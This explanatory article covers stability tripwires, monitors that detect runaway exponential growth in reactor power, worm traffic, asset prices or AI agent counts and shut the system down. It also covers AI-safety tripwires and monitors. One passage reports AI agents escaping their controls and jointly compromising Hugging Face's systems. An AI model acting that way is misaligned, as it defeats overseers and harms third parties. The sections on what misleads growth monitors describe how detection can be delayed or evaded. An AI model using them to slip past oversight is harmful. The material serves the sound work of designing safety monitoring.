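# Stability tripwires: detecting runaway growth in a monitored metric and shutting the system down

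## What is a stability tripwire?

A stability tripwire is a safety mechanism that monitors a metric of a system and shuts the system down if the metric's growth indicates that the system is running away. The metric may be the power of a nuclear reactor, the training loss of an AI model (a measure of its errors while it learns), or the number of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) working on a network.

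Every tripwire has three parts: a metric that it monitors, a decision rule that uses the readings to judge whether the system is stable, and a cut-off that stops the system. Refinery engineers call the corresponding equipment the sensing element, the logic solver and the final element. Designers have to count the delay in each of them, according to an article in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), because some sensors are slow enough to matter. Nuclear plants have the same arrangement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes switches that sense the water level in the reactor vessel. If the level drops too low, relays send a signal, and control rods slide fully into the core within a handful of seconds and stop the reaction. The plant has several sensors and relay channels for this, so that a single broken part does not shut down a healthy reactor.

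A kill switch is any mechanism that stops the system, whether a person or a monitor activates it. A red button on a wall is a kill switch. It becomes part of a tripwire once a monitor can activate it by applying a decision rule to a metric.

An alarm alerts a person to check the system, while a trip shuts it down automatically. Industrial plants usually set the alarm to sound before the trip point, because a trip interrupts production and an operator may be able to correct the fault in time. In AI, OpenAI has set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It did so after its agents escaped their intended controls in 2026 and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

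A false alarm occurs when the monitor reports instability in a stable system. If the report triggers a cut-off, the result is a spurious trip. A missed detection occurs when the monitor fails to report a real instability before the metric reaches the damage limit. Even a correct report comes after a detection delay, the time from the start of growth to the report. Spurious trips can be expensive. The refinery engineers in PTQ had a steam plant whose shutdown could disrupt the whole refinery, so they added a lower trip point with a built-in wait. The wait gave the ordinary control system time to recover from a lesser fault by itself, and the plant stayed safe in simulation.

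The two basic decision rules are a level threshold, which acts when the metric passes a fixed value, and a growth threshold, which acts when the metric's estimated growth rate does. The growth rate is the change in the natural logarithm of the metric per unit of time, so 0.095 an hour is about 10% an hour. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. Reactor operators express growth in their own units, which are defined in the US Department of Energy training handbook *Reactor Kinetics Summary* (1993). The reactor period is the time in which power changes by a factor of e (about 2.718), so a shorter period means faster growth. The startup rate is the number of factors of ten by which power changes per minute.

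The research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has both kinds of threshold. The conference slides *Status Update on MITR Digital NSS Upgrade* (TRTR, 2017) describe its safety system when engineers were planning a digital replacement. Three channels measured the period and tripped at 10 seconds, and three measured the neutron flux and tripped at a power of 6.5 megawatts. Any one of the six could shut the reactor down.

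The reactor needs both a growth threshold and a level threshold. Suppose the power is only 1 kilowatt but grows with a period of 10 seconds, doubling about every 7 seconds. A growth threshold can act as soon as the meter has a reliable reading. A level threshold of 6.5 megawatts doesn't trip for another 88 seconds, and by then the power has multiplied 6,500 times. If the power instead rises with a period of ten minutes, the period channels never trip, and only the level threshold stops the rise.

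Growth alone does not prove that anything is wrong. Operators deliberately increase a reactor's power whenever they start it up, just as a company may deliberately add AI agents. A period limit of 10 seconds allows for a normal startup because it forbids only growth faster than operators should ever want.

### Feedback and the multiplication factor

A system is stable if a small disturbance dies away and unstable if it grows. The disturbance shrinks with every round if each unit of disturbance produces, on average, less than one further unit, and grows exponentially if each produces more than one.

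The nuclear chain reaction is the standard example. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases several new neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. A textbook chapter, University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, defines the multiplication factor, k, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. The reaction is subcritical and fades if k is below 1, critical and steady if k is exactly 1, and supercritical and growing if k is above 1. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool, *neutron multiplicity* (1999), describe a critical reaction as one in which, on average, exactly one of the neutrons from each fission causes another fission. The rest leak out of the core or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. A handbook, DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), therefore defines k as the number of neutrons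 produced by fission in one generation divided by the number lost through absorption and leakage in the previous generation.

After n generations, N neutrons have become N × kⁿ. If k is 0.9, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 350 after ten generations and to practically none after a hundred. If k is 1.1, they grow to about 2,600 after ten generations and nearly 14 million after a hundred. The two reactors differ little in how much they change from one generation to the next, so a monitor that compared only consecutive generations might not tell them apart.

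In a critical reactor, where k = 1, an extra neutron has, on average, one successor in every later generation, so the disturbance neither grows nor disappears. Power reactors run at k = 1, so they need feedback to be stable. In most designs, a rise in power heats the fuel, which lowers k and brings the power back down. Some disturbances also oscillate, and engineers track these with the decay ratio, the size of one swing divided by the size of the one before. A ratio below 1 means the swings are shrinking, and a ratio above 1 means they are growing.

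The multiplication factor k determines whether the metric grows or shrinks, but the speed also depends on the generation time, which is the average time one round of feedback takes. The growth rate is ln k divided by the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions and applies it to AI systems that help build their successors. One of his examples is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. If each pass made the sound 10% stronger, the volume would double in less than a second. A research loop with the same 10% gain but three months per round would take almost two years to double its output.

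Most fission neutrons appear immediately, but nuclear power depends on the small fraction that appear later, some of them minutes later, as the fragments of the split nuclei decay. Reactors operate in the range where the chain reaction needs these later neutrons to keep going, which lengthens the average generation time and slows growth enough for control rods to act. A bomb's chain reaction doesn't need them and goes through some 80 generations in less than a microsecond, too fast for any tripwire to respond.

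### Steady, exponential and accelerating growth

People often confuse two questions about a rising metric. One is whether the metric is steady or growing exponentially. The other is whether the exponential growth rate is increasing.

A metric x with growth rate g follows the equation dx/dt = gx, which means it changes in proportion to its own size. If g is zero, the metric is steady, as in hourly readings of 100, 100, 100 and 100. If g is positive and constant, growth is exponential and x(t) = x₀e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting value. Readings of 100, 110, 121 and 133, for example, grow exponentially at 10% an hour. If g rises with time, growth is accelerating, as in readings of 100, 110, 132 and 172, which increase by 10%, 20% and 30%. On a logarithmic chart, the steady series is flat, the exponential one is a straight slope and the accelerating one bends upward.

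A stability tripwire only has to distinguish a steady metric from one that is growing exponentially. Unchecked exponential growth eventually passes any limit, so nobody needs to show that the growth rate is rising before stopping it. Debates about runaway AI progress are mostly about whether the growth rate is rising, which is harder to establish because AI capabilities may grow exponentially for years at a constant rate. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other questions, how early an observer could tell constant-rate exponential growth from accelerating growth.

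Accelerating growth does not necessarily reach infinity at a finite time. Ord gives the example of a metric that grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months. If that pattern continued, the metric would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but finite at every moment. Ord calls growth that does reach infinity at a finite time singular, and it requires stronger conditions. Growth is singular if dx/dt is proportional to x raised to a power above 1, but not if dx/dt is proportional to x log x, although that growth is also faster than exponential. Extrapolating to a date when a metric becomes infinite is risky. For example, in 1960 von Foerster and two co-authors fitted world population to a curve that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026.

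### The time budget

A tripwire is useful only if it stops the system before the damage. Suppose the metric stands at x and grows at a constant rate g towards a damage limit L. It arrives when xe^(gt) = L, which gives

t = ln(L/x) / g.

Detection and response together must take no longer than that time. If x is 100 and L is 10,000, the ratio L/x is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. If x grows 10% an hour, the time available is 4.6 divided by 0.095 (the natural logarithm of 1.1), or about 48 hours. At 1% an hour, it is about 463 hours, or just over 19 days.

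| Growth per hour | Growth rate g, per hour | Doubling time | Time from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00995 | 70 hours | 463 hours |
| 10% | 0.0953 | 7.3 hours | 48 hours |
| 50% | 0.405 | 1.7 hours | 11 hours |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 hour | 6.6 hours |

If a monitor needs ten hours of readings to detect the growth reliably, a duty officer needs six hours to confirm it, and the cut-off takes one hour, the whole procedure takes 17 hours. At 10% growth an hour, this leaves plenty of time, and the metric has reached only about 500 when the system stops. At 50% an hour, the same procedure finishes about six hours after the damage occurs.

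Because the budget depends on the logarithm of the ratio, raising L tenfold, to 100,000, adds only 24 hours at 10% an hour. The logarithm also limits how much time a level threshold can leave. A threshold at half the damage limit leaves exactly one doubling time to respond, however large the limit is. That is 70 hours at 1% an hour, but only 1.7 hours at 50%. A growth threshold could in principle act while the metric is still near 100 and leave most of the budget, provided that the monitor can estimate the growth rate from so little data.

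Safety engineers call the budget the process safety time. EEMUA's glossary entry *Process Safety Time*, following IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The timeline in PTQ shows that part of this time has passed when the process reaches the trip point, so the cut-off must act in the time that remains. A common rule of thumb allows the safety function less than half the process safety time, or less than 24 hours in the 48-hour example. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, regards the one-half figure as a judgement about how cautious to be.

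The formula assumes a constant growth rate, so it overestimates the time available if growth is accelerating. For example, if a metric starts at 100 and grows by 10% in the first hour, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it passes 10,000 during the eleventh hour. An observer who applied the formula to the first hour's 10% growth would expect the metric to take 48 hours from the start to reach that level.

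### How AI safety came to use the word

The AI sense of "tripwire" goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI that surpasses human intelligence, which lists tripwires among the ways to limit what an AI system can do. *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's post for an online reading group on the book, summarises a tripwire as a mechanism that tests the system without its knowledge and shuts it down if it crosses some boundary. The boundary could concern its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its thinking. Grace worried that a tripwire only delays a dangerous AI, while someone less careful builds another. A delay is usually enough for a reactor, since the engineers can find the fault and restart it.

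*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides tripwires into two types. Semantic tripwires check the contents of an AI's thoughts or plans, for example for signs that it plans to deceive its developers. Technical tripwires check features of its operation that do not depend on how it thinks, such as whether it has modified itself. A tripwire on a metric's growth is technical, because one can count active agents, for example, without reading their thoughts. The paper considered it too early to design the contents of semantic tripwires, because most of the relevant algorithms did not exist yet. Semantic monitoring has since become possible. Axios reports that OpenAI's new response system includes an AI "security guard" that monitors the reasoning other models write out as they work.

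The wiki entry *Tripwire* on the online forum LessWrong uses this older meaning. It describes a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (roughly, an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and automatically shuts the AI down.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" differently, to mean a capability that triggers an if-then commitment. If a model has the capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if it doesn't. His six candidates include the ability to guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research. Crossing a tripwire obliges people to take precautions, such as stronger security against theft of the model, but doesn't switch anything off. Developers have to test for these capabilities rather than monitor a metric, and Karnofsky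 thought most tests at the time were far easier than the dangerous tasks they were meant to represent. AI companies have also set thresholds on the speed of AI research. According to a critical online post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the threshold is five times the earlier pace at OpenAI and twice at Anthropic. Crossing these growth thresholds triggers a company decision rather than an automatic shutdown.

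## How does a monitor tell a steady signal from an exponentially growing one?

The logarithm of an exponentially growing signal rises in a straight line, so the simplest test is to fit a line to the logarithm of the readings and check whether it slopes upward. But readings contain errors, and a handful of them can slope upward by chance, so the monitor must also compare the fitted slope with how large a slope chance could produce.

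This works well if the errors are independent and only instability makes the metric rise, but often neither is true. Chemical engineers, network security researchers and economists have each designed tests for their own signals, and all of these tests have weaknesses.

### Fitting a line to the logarithm

Suppose a monitor takes n readings at equal intervals, and yᵢ is the natural logarithm of the reading at time tᵢ. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gives the slope

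slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages. The slope is an estimate of the growth rate g. If the errors in yᵢ are independent and have standard deviation σ, the variance of the slope is σ² divided by the sum in the denominator. For readings one interval apart, that sum equals n(n² − 1)/12, so the standard error of the slope is

σ√(12/(n(n² − 1))) per interval.

If σ = 0.2, a typical reading is about 20% too high or too low. Two consecutive hourly readings can't reliably reveal growth of 10% an hour, because it adds only 0.095 to their difference, which has a standard error of 0.28. With eight readings, the standard error of the slope falls to 0.031, so the same growth is three standard errors above zero. Growth of 1% an hour takes about 36 readings to reach three standard errors. A steady metric produces a slope that large relative to its standard error about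 once in 740 tests by chance, but a monitor that repeats the test every hour has many chances to raise a false alarm.

Ten times weaker growth needs only 4.6 times as many readings. Each extra reading adds data and also makes the line longer, and readings far from the middle of a line determine its slope more precisely than readings near the middle. The sum in the denominator has n terms, and their size grows as n², so the sum grows as n³ and the standard error shrinks as n^(−3/2). Setting g equal to three standard errors gives

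n ≈ (3σ√12 / g)^(2/3),

which makes the required number of readings proportional to g^(−2/3).

The table applies this to a metric that starts at 100 and has a damage limit of 10,000.

| Growth per hour | Hourly readings needed | Hours from first to last reading | Metric at the last reading | Share of the time to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 35 | 142 | 8% |
| 10% | 8 | 7 | 195 | 14% |
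| 50% | 4 | 3 | 338 | 26% |
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 400 | 30% |

When the growth rate g is higher, detection takes fewer hours but uses a larger share of the time budget. The budget shrinks as 1/g, while detection time shrinks only as g^(−2/3).

These figures are for the average case, where errors push the estimate below three standard errors about half the time. A 90% chance of detection requires about 10 readings for growth of 10% an hour and 45 for growth of 1%. The designer also has to know σ beforehand, for example from a long steady period, because three or four readings are too few to estimate it.

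A monitor can detect growth sooner by taking more frequent readings. With a reading every 15 minutes, it detects growth of 10% an hour after 20 readings, which takes less than five hours instead of seven. The gain depends on the errors being independent, but readings taken a second apart usually have the same error.

The length of the window also affects the estimated growth rate. Suppose a monitor fits a line to the last 36 hourly readings, and the metric was steady for the first 28 and then began to grow at 10% an hour. The fitted slope is about 1.3% an hour, which is four standard errors above zero, so the monitor detects the growth but badly underestimates its speed. An operator who put 1.3% into the time-budget formula would expect the metric to reach 10,000 in about 12 days, when it will get there in 40 hours. A second monitor with a short window would correct the estimate.

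Engineers detect a growing oscillation by comparing successive peaks rather than fitting a straight line, because the average can stay flat while the swings widen.

### The Hub–Jones criterion for chemical reactors

Many industrial reactions release heat and run faster as they get hotter. A jacket of cooling liquid around the vessel normally carries the heat away. If the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket removes it, the temperature rises, the reaction speeds up, and the vessel may burst.

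In 1986, Hub and Jones proposed a warning rule that needs only two thermometers, one in the reactor and one in the jacket. Casson, Salzano and Maschio (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Thermal Stability Criteria of Hydrogen Peroxide*, give it as two inequalities:

d²T_R/dt² > 0 and d(T_R − T_J)/dt > 0,

where T_R is the reactor temperature and T_J the jacket temperature. The monitor smooths the readings, calculates both derivatives and raises the alarm when both are positive.

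A positive second derivative means that the temperature curve bends upward on an ordinary chart, as an exponential curve always does. A linear rise has a second derivative of zero, and one that is levelling off has a negative second derivative. The other inequality requires the reactor to be heating up relative to its jacket. This is meant to exclude cases where the jacket is heating the reactor, as when operators warm up a batch.

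The rule does not depend on the reaction's chemistry, but it is very sensitive to noise. If a thermometer takes a reading every second with a random error of 0.1 °C, a second derivative calculated from three consecutive readings has an error of about 0.25 °C per second squared. If the reactor is 10 °C too hot and the excess grows by 1% a second, the true second derivative is only 0.001 °C per second squared. In a steady reactor, noise alone makes each derivative positive about half the time.

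Smoothing reduces the noise but delays detection. Casson and colleagues heated two grams of hydrogen peroxide solution at 100 °C until it decomposed. After they smoothed the data over 21 points, the rule gave an alarm at minute 46, six minutes before the temperature spike. With 5-point smoothing, the second derivative was much noisier.

In *Investigation of models for online runaway detection*, Schmidt, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test because they included normal operation. They carried out 16 experiments with acetic anhydride and methanol in a 1.7-litre reaction calorimeter, a small reactor with precise temperature control. In one, they raised and lowered the temperature within permitted limits, and the Hub–Jones rule, with both thresholds at zero, produced 824 false alarms. When the team raised the thresholds to the average positive values from a separate heating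 and cooling test, the false alarms fell to 29.

They also switched off the thermostat to let a reaction run away, and the mixture reached 156 °C within six minutes. With the raised thresholds, the Hub–Jones rule gave its first valid alarm after 42 seconds, about 12% of the time the mixture took to reach its peak temperature, and 99 of its 110 alarms were valid.

The same experiments suggest that measuring the jacket temperature helps. The older Thomas–Bowes rule requires the reactor temperature to be rising at an increasing rate, but doesn't use the jacket temperature. It still gave 246 false alarms in the normal run after the engineers had raised its thresholds. A third rule, the divergence criterion, checks whether small differences in the reactor's state are growing over time. Its false alarms fell from 2,921 to 5, but it detected the runaway only 72 seconds before the peak, when 80%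 of the time to the peak had passed.

Molga and Lewak (2012), in *Numerical and Experimental Comparison of On-line Methods for Detection of Thermal Runaway*, consider the Hub–Jones rule unsuitable for semi-batch reactors, into which operators feed one ingredient gradually. The rule assumes a constant cooling surface, but the liquid in a semi-batch reactor covers more of the wall as the vessel fills. They used the rule successfully on a batch reactor, into which operators load all the ingredients at the start.

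Casson and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the process industry had widely adopted the rule. However, Schmidt and colleagues found in 2025 that no such detection model had come into general use, partly because researchers had usually validated each model on a single type of reaction. Hundreds of false alarms in one normal run would also give a plant manager good reason to leave a detector switched off.

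### Trend detection for Internet worms

An Internet worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Many worms try addresses at random, and every computer they infect starts doing the same. If N computers are vulnerable and I of them are infected, the standard epidemic model is

dI/dt = rI(N − I),

where r is the rate of infection per pair of computers. While I is much smaller than N, the bracket is practically equal to N, and I grows exponentially at the rate rN.

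The detector in Zou, Gong and colleagues (2005), in *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms*, makes use of this early phase. It counts attempts to contact addresses that no computer uses. Such attempts occur all the time, and their number can surge for harmless reasons, so a high count is not enough for a report. The procedure is:

1. Count the attempts every minute, and compare the count with twice the normal average.
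2. After three consecutive counts above that level, start to estimate the growth rate. Subtract the normal average from every count.
3. Update the estimate every minute with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next reading from its current estimate, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference.
4. Report a worm if the estimate settles around a positive constant. Dismiss the surge if it converges to zero or fluctuates around it.

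When the growth rate is constant, a Kalman filter updates a least-squares fit without recalculating it from scratch. Zou and colleagues tried three versions, and the one that fitted a line to the logarithm of the counts worked best. As the worm spreads, random errors become smaller relative to the count, so the logarithms become less noisy. They therefore gave the latest readings the most weight.

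The paper tests the detector on simulations of Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001. Each infected computer in the simulation tried 358 addresses a minute on average, which gives a growth rate of about 3% a minute and a doubling time of 23 minutes. The monitors covered about a million addresses, or one in 4,096. In the run described in detail, the counts passed the starting level at minute 126 and the filter started at minute 128. By minute 157, its estimate of the growth rate had settled at a positive value, and the worm had infected 0.3% of the vulnerable computers. The worm reached 80% at minute 400, so the detector gave about four hours' warning. The other 99 runs gave similar results.

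Most of the delay came before the filter started. The worm first had to produce as much traffic as the normal background, about 30 attempts a minute. Because the detector monitored only one address in 4,096, this required roughly 340 infected computers. Reaching that point took 128 minutes, and estimating the growth rate then took at most 29 more.

Where the monitors were placed also mattered. Zou and colleagues simulated a second worm, modelled on Blaster, which tries addresses in numerical order. Monitoring sixteen large blocks of addresses often gave poor data, because most infected computers would take days to reach one of them. Spreading the same number of addresses across 1,024 small blocks and smoothing the data more let the detector recognise the worm before it had infected 1.3% of the vulnerable computers.

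All the reported runs contained a worm, so they show how early the detector responds but not how often it raises false alarms. The paper also sets no numerical limit for when an estimate has "settled", which an automatic trip would need. The designer also has to choose the interval between readings before knowing how fast the worm will spread. One minute suits Code Red, but Slammer, a 2003 worm, could finish spreading in about ten minutes. Zou and colleagues suggest running several estimators in parallel with different intervals.

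### Explosive-root tests for asset bubbles

Economists face a similar problem when they ask whether a rising share price is a bubble, in which buyers pay more because they expect the price to rise further. Their tests compare each change in the metric with its current level. The basic regression is

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = a + b·yₜ₋₁ + error,

where yₜ is the metric at time t. The full version also includes some recent changes in y, to allow for short-lived patterns.

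The coefficient b measures feedback. If each unit of the metric produces k units in the next period and a constant inflow adds a units, then yₜ = a + k·yₜ₋₁, and b is k − 1. The equivalent of k in a reactor is the multiplication factor. Disturbances die away if b is negative and grow if b is positive, in which case economists call the series explosive. If b is zero, the series is a random walk, in which every shock stays in the total without growing or fading.

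The table shows what happens to a metric that starts at zero and receives an inflow of 10 units an hour.

| Hours | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 34 | 40 | 46 |
| 8 | 57 | 80 | 114 |
| 16 | 81 | 160 | 359 |
| 32 | 97 | 320 | 2,011 |

With k = 0.9 the metric levels off near 100, with k = 1 it grows linearly, and with k = 1.1 it grows exponentially. After four hours, each metric is still only about 15% from the next, which is less than a reading error of 20%. All three have grown a lot by then, so a positive log slope would not identify the unstable one.

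Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, start by assuming that the price is a random walk, possibly with a slight upward drift. They divide the estimate of b by its standard error and report explosive behaviour if the result exceeds a critical value. They repeat the calculation for every start and end date, subject to a minimum length, and keep the largest result. The critical value has to allow for all these attempts, since the largest of many results will be high by chance alone.

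An earlier version of the test always started at the first observation. This made it weak on long histories, because a bubble that has already burst looks like a return to normal and lowers the estimate of b. Phillips and colleagues compared the two versions on the price-dividend ratio of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1871 to 2010. The new version identified the crash of 1929, the boom of 1954, the crash of October 1987, the Internet stock bubble of the 1990s and the subprime crisis of 2007–2008. The earlier version found only two episodes and missed the subprime crisis. A CUSUM procedure, which adds up small deviations until the total passes a limit, also found far fewer episodes than the new version.

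The new test also detected the banking panic of 1907 and the stock market crash of 1974, when prices fell. A positive b means that departures from equilibrium grow in either direction, so a tripwire using this test would have to check separately that the metric was rising. It is also hard to tell how many of the test's detections in real prices are false. Economists broadly agree on the famous booms and crashes but have no agreed list of periods without a bubble, and some doubt that bubbles exist.

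### What misleads a growth monitor

A constant background hides early growth. Suppose a company permanently runs 100 AI agents, and an extra agent starts a group that grows by 10% an hour. Over the first 24 hours, the total rises only from 101 to 110, an average of 0.35% an hour. After 48 hours, the new group is almost as large as the permanent one, but the total is still growing at less than 5% an hour. By then, half the time before the total reaches 10,000 has passed. The total also curves upward on a logarithmic chart, so the new group's constant growth rate can look like a rising one.

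Subtracting the background solves this if the background is steady. Zou and colleagues could subtract it because the unwanted traffic in the real data behind their simulations varied little. If a background of 100 fluctuates by 20 from hour to hour, the fluctuations still hide a growing group of 10 after the subtraction.

A monitor can also mistake linear growth for exponential growth. If a metric starts at 100 and gains 10 units an hour, a line fitted to the logarithms of its first ten readings has a slope of about 7% an hour, which is more than three standard errors above zero when σ is 0.2. From that slope, an operator would expect the metric to reach 10,000 in 65 hours, but it will take 990. In principle the Hub–Jones rule gives no alarm, because a linear rise has a second derivative of zero, and the worm detector's estimate declines instead of settling. Both methods still need time to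 distinguish linear from exponential growth. After nine hours, the linear metric is at 190 and one that grows by 10% an hour is at 236, a gap not much larger than a typical reading error.

Growth that will level off is even harder to recognise, because it starts out exponential. In the epidemic model the growth rate is rN(1 − I/N), so when a worm has infected 5% of the vulnerable computers, its growth rate is still 95% of the initial value. A normal chemical reaction can go through a similar phase. Kouhili, Vernières-Hassimi and Estel (2022), in *Performance of Runaway Detection in a Batch Reactor using Thermal Runaway Criteria*, simulated cooling failures and found that the Thomas–Bowes rule usually detected them within a minute. But it gave a false alarm at the start of every normal reaction, when the temperature curve bends upward for a while.

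It is very hard to predict from early readings where the growth will stop, but knowing the mechanism can help. Zou and colleagues estimated how many computers were vulnerable to a worm by multiplying the worm's growth rate by the number of possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, and dividing by the number of addresses each infected computer tries per minute. If the predicted ceiling is below the damage limit, the growth may be harmless. If it is above, the tripwire should treat the growth like any other exponential growth.

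A one-time jump can also produce a convincing slope. If a metric is 100 for four hours and 200 for the next four, the fitted growth rate is 14% an hour, more than four standard errors above zero. The slope returns to zero once all the readings in the window come from the new level. The worm detector therefore waits until its estimate either settles at a positive value or falls to zero, which prevents a false alarm but delays the response to real growth.

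No analysis of the metric alone can rule out outside demand as the cause of growth. The number of agents may rise because agents are starting more agents, which is feedback, or because customers are sending more requests. Customer demand can also grow exponentially, and then the two curves have the same shape. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with share prices. If investors change how heavily they discount future income, a price can look explosive for a time without a bubble.

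The remedy is to measure the outside cause as well. A company could monitor the number of agents per customer request, which stays steady if demand is the only reason for the growth. The Hub–Jones rule similarly compares the reactor with its jacket, but Schmidt and colleagues still got false alarms when they heated the reactor on purpose. Zou and colleagues assumed that only worms cause exponential growth in traffic to unused addresses. They suggested further checks to distinguish a worm from a denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a few targets with traffic.

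The simple log-slope test is least reliable when errors accumulate over time. Its standard-error formula assumes that an error in one reading has no effect on the next. That may be true of a faulty sensor, but if 20 extra agents happen to start at noon and keep running, they are still in the count at one o'clock. If the logarithm of a metric follows a random walk with no tendency to grow, a line fitted to 36 readings will typically have a slope, upward or downward, about seven times its apparent standard error. More data makes the problem worse, raising the typical ratio to about 15 with 144 readings.

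For such a metric, a better method is to average the hourly changes in the logarithm. If each change has a random part with standard deviation s, the average of n changes has a standard error of s/√n. An average change of g equals three standard errors when n = (3s/g)², so growth ten times weaker takes a hundred times as long to detect. A metric that starts at 100 and grows 10% an hour reaches a limit of 10,000 in 48 hours. With s = 0.2, detecting that growth takes about 40 hours, which leaves only 8 hours before the metric reaches the limit. At 1% an hour, detection takes about five months, but the metric reaches the limit in 19 days.

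## How are false alarms, missed detections and delay traded against each other?

A monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms, but it detects real growth later, and sometimes too late. With the same readings, a designer can reduce false alarms only by accepting more missed detections or a longer delay. Statisticians have worked out the best possible tradeoff for a single metric with known noise.

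### Why a test designed for one look fails when repeated

A test that requires three standard errors gives a false alarm about once in 740 tests. An hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year, so a steady metric exceeds the limit about 12 times a year on average. Some of those times fall in consecutive hours, because consecutive tests share most of their readings, but the operator still gets several false alarms a year from a healthy system.

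Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results while patients are still joining. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how repeated checks affect the error rate of a test that wrongly finds a difference between two equal treatments 5% of the time. If researchers repeat the test as data come in and stop at the first positive result, the error rate rises to 19% after ten looks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. With no limit on the number of looks, it reaches 100%. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found a similar rate of 37.6% after 100 looks.

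The error rate climbs to 100% because the sum of n independent random errors typically grows as √n, and so does the test's limit on that sum. The sum therefore keeps getting new chances to cross the limit, however long the test runs.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look. Ten looks at the 1.06% level have the same overall error rate as one look at 5%. But the researchers must choose the number of looks in advance, and a tripwire that runs for years has no fixed number of looks.

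Newer "anytime-valid" tests allow unlimited looks at the data. In the simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, they gave about 2% false positives over the same 100 looks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey, testing the data after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500, and false positives also stayed below 5%.

These tests use a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the readings are if the metric is growing than if it is steady. If the metric is steady, the ratio averages 1 at every reading. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

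### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald used the same ratio in the 1940s for a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a monitor records the hourly change x in the logarithm of a metric. If the metric is steady, x averages zero. If it is growing by 10% an hour, x averages g = 0.0953. In both cases x has a random part with standard deviation s = 0.1, independent from hour to hour. The test works as follows:

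1. Calculate the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the latest change. For normally distributed noise it is (g/s²)(x − g/2), which here is 9.53 × (x − 0.0477).
2. Add it to a running total.
3. Report growth if the total reaches an upper limit, and report a steady metric if it falls to a lower limit.
4. Otherwise take another reading and repeat.

A change of more than 0.0477, which is halfway between the two averages, raises the total, and a smaller change lowers it. The limits depend on the error rates the designer accepts, and are about 4.6 and −3.0 for 1% false alarms and 5% missed detections.

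The test then needs an average of about nine readings if the metric is growing and six if it is steady, by Wald's approximate formulas. A test with a fixed number of readings and the same error rates needs 18. Sequential tests save readings because most cases are clear early. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls it a myth that sequential methods must be less effective because they have to allow for repeated looks at the data. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) cites a 1948 proof that, if readings are independent, no other test with these error rates needs fewer on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

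Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but a tripwire has to detect growth that may begin long after monitoring starts. Removing the lower limit so that the test keeps running would not help, because the total would fall to about −450 during 1,000 steady hours, and the metric would then have to grow for another 1,000 hours to bring it back to zero.

### Page's CUSUM and Lorden's limit

In 1954 E. S. Page solved this with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which never lets the total fall below zero. It is in effect a series of Wald tests, with a new test starting whenever the previous one indicates that the metric is steady. The table shows CUSUM running for five hours with the same numbers as above.

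| Hour | Change in the logarithm | Added to the sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.93 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.20 | +1.45 | 1.45 |
| 4 | +0.05 | +0.02 | 1.47 |
| 5 | +0.15 | +0.98 | 2.45 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. It stores only the current sum and doesn't need the start time of the growth. While the metric is steady, each reading lowers the sum by 0.454 on average, so the sum stays close to zero. Once the metric is growing by 10% an hour, each reading raises the sum by 0.454 on average.

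*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of the threshold in a simulated series of readings. The average shifts upward at reading 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a chart of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 readings later. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted faster, but it gave a false alarm at reading 112.

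In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved how good this trade can get. He measured the delay in the worst case, where the earlier readings are as misleading as possible. If false alarms are on average T readings apart, and T is large, no method can achieve a delay much shorter than

ln T / D,

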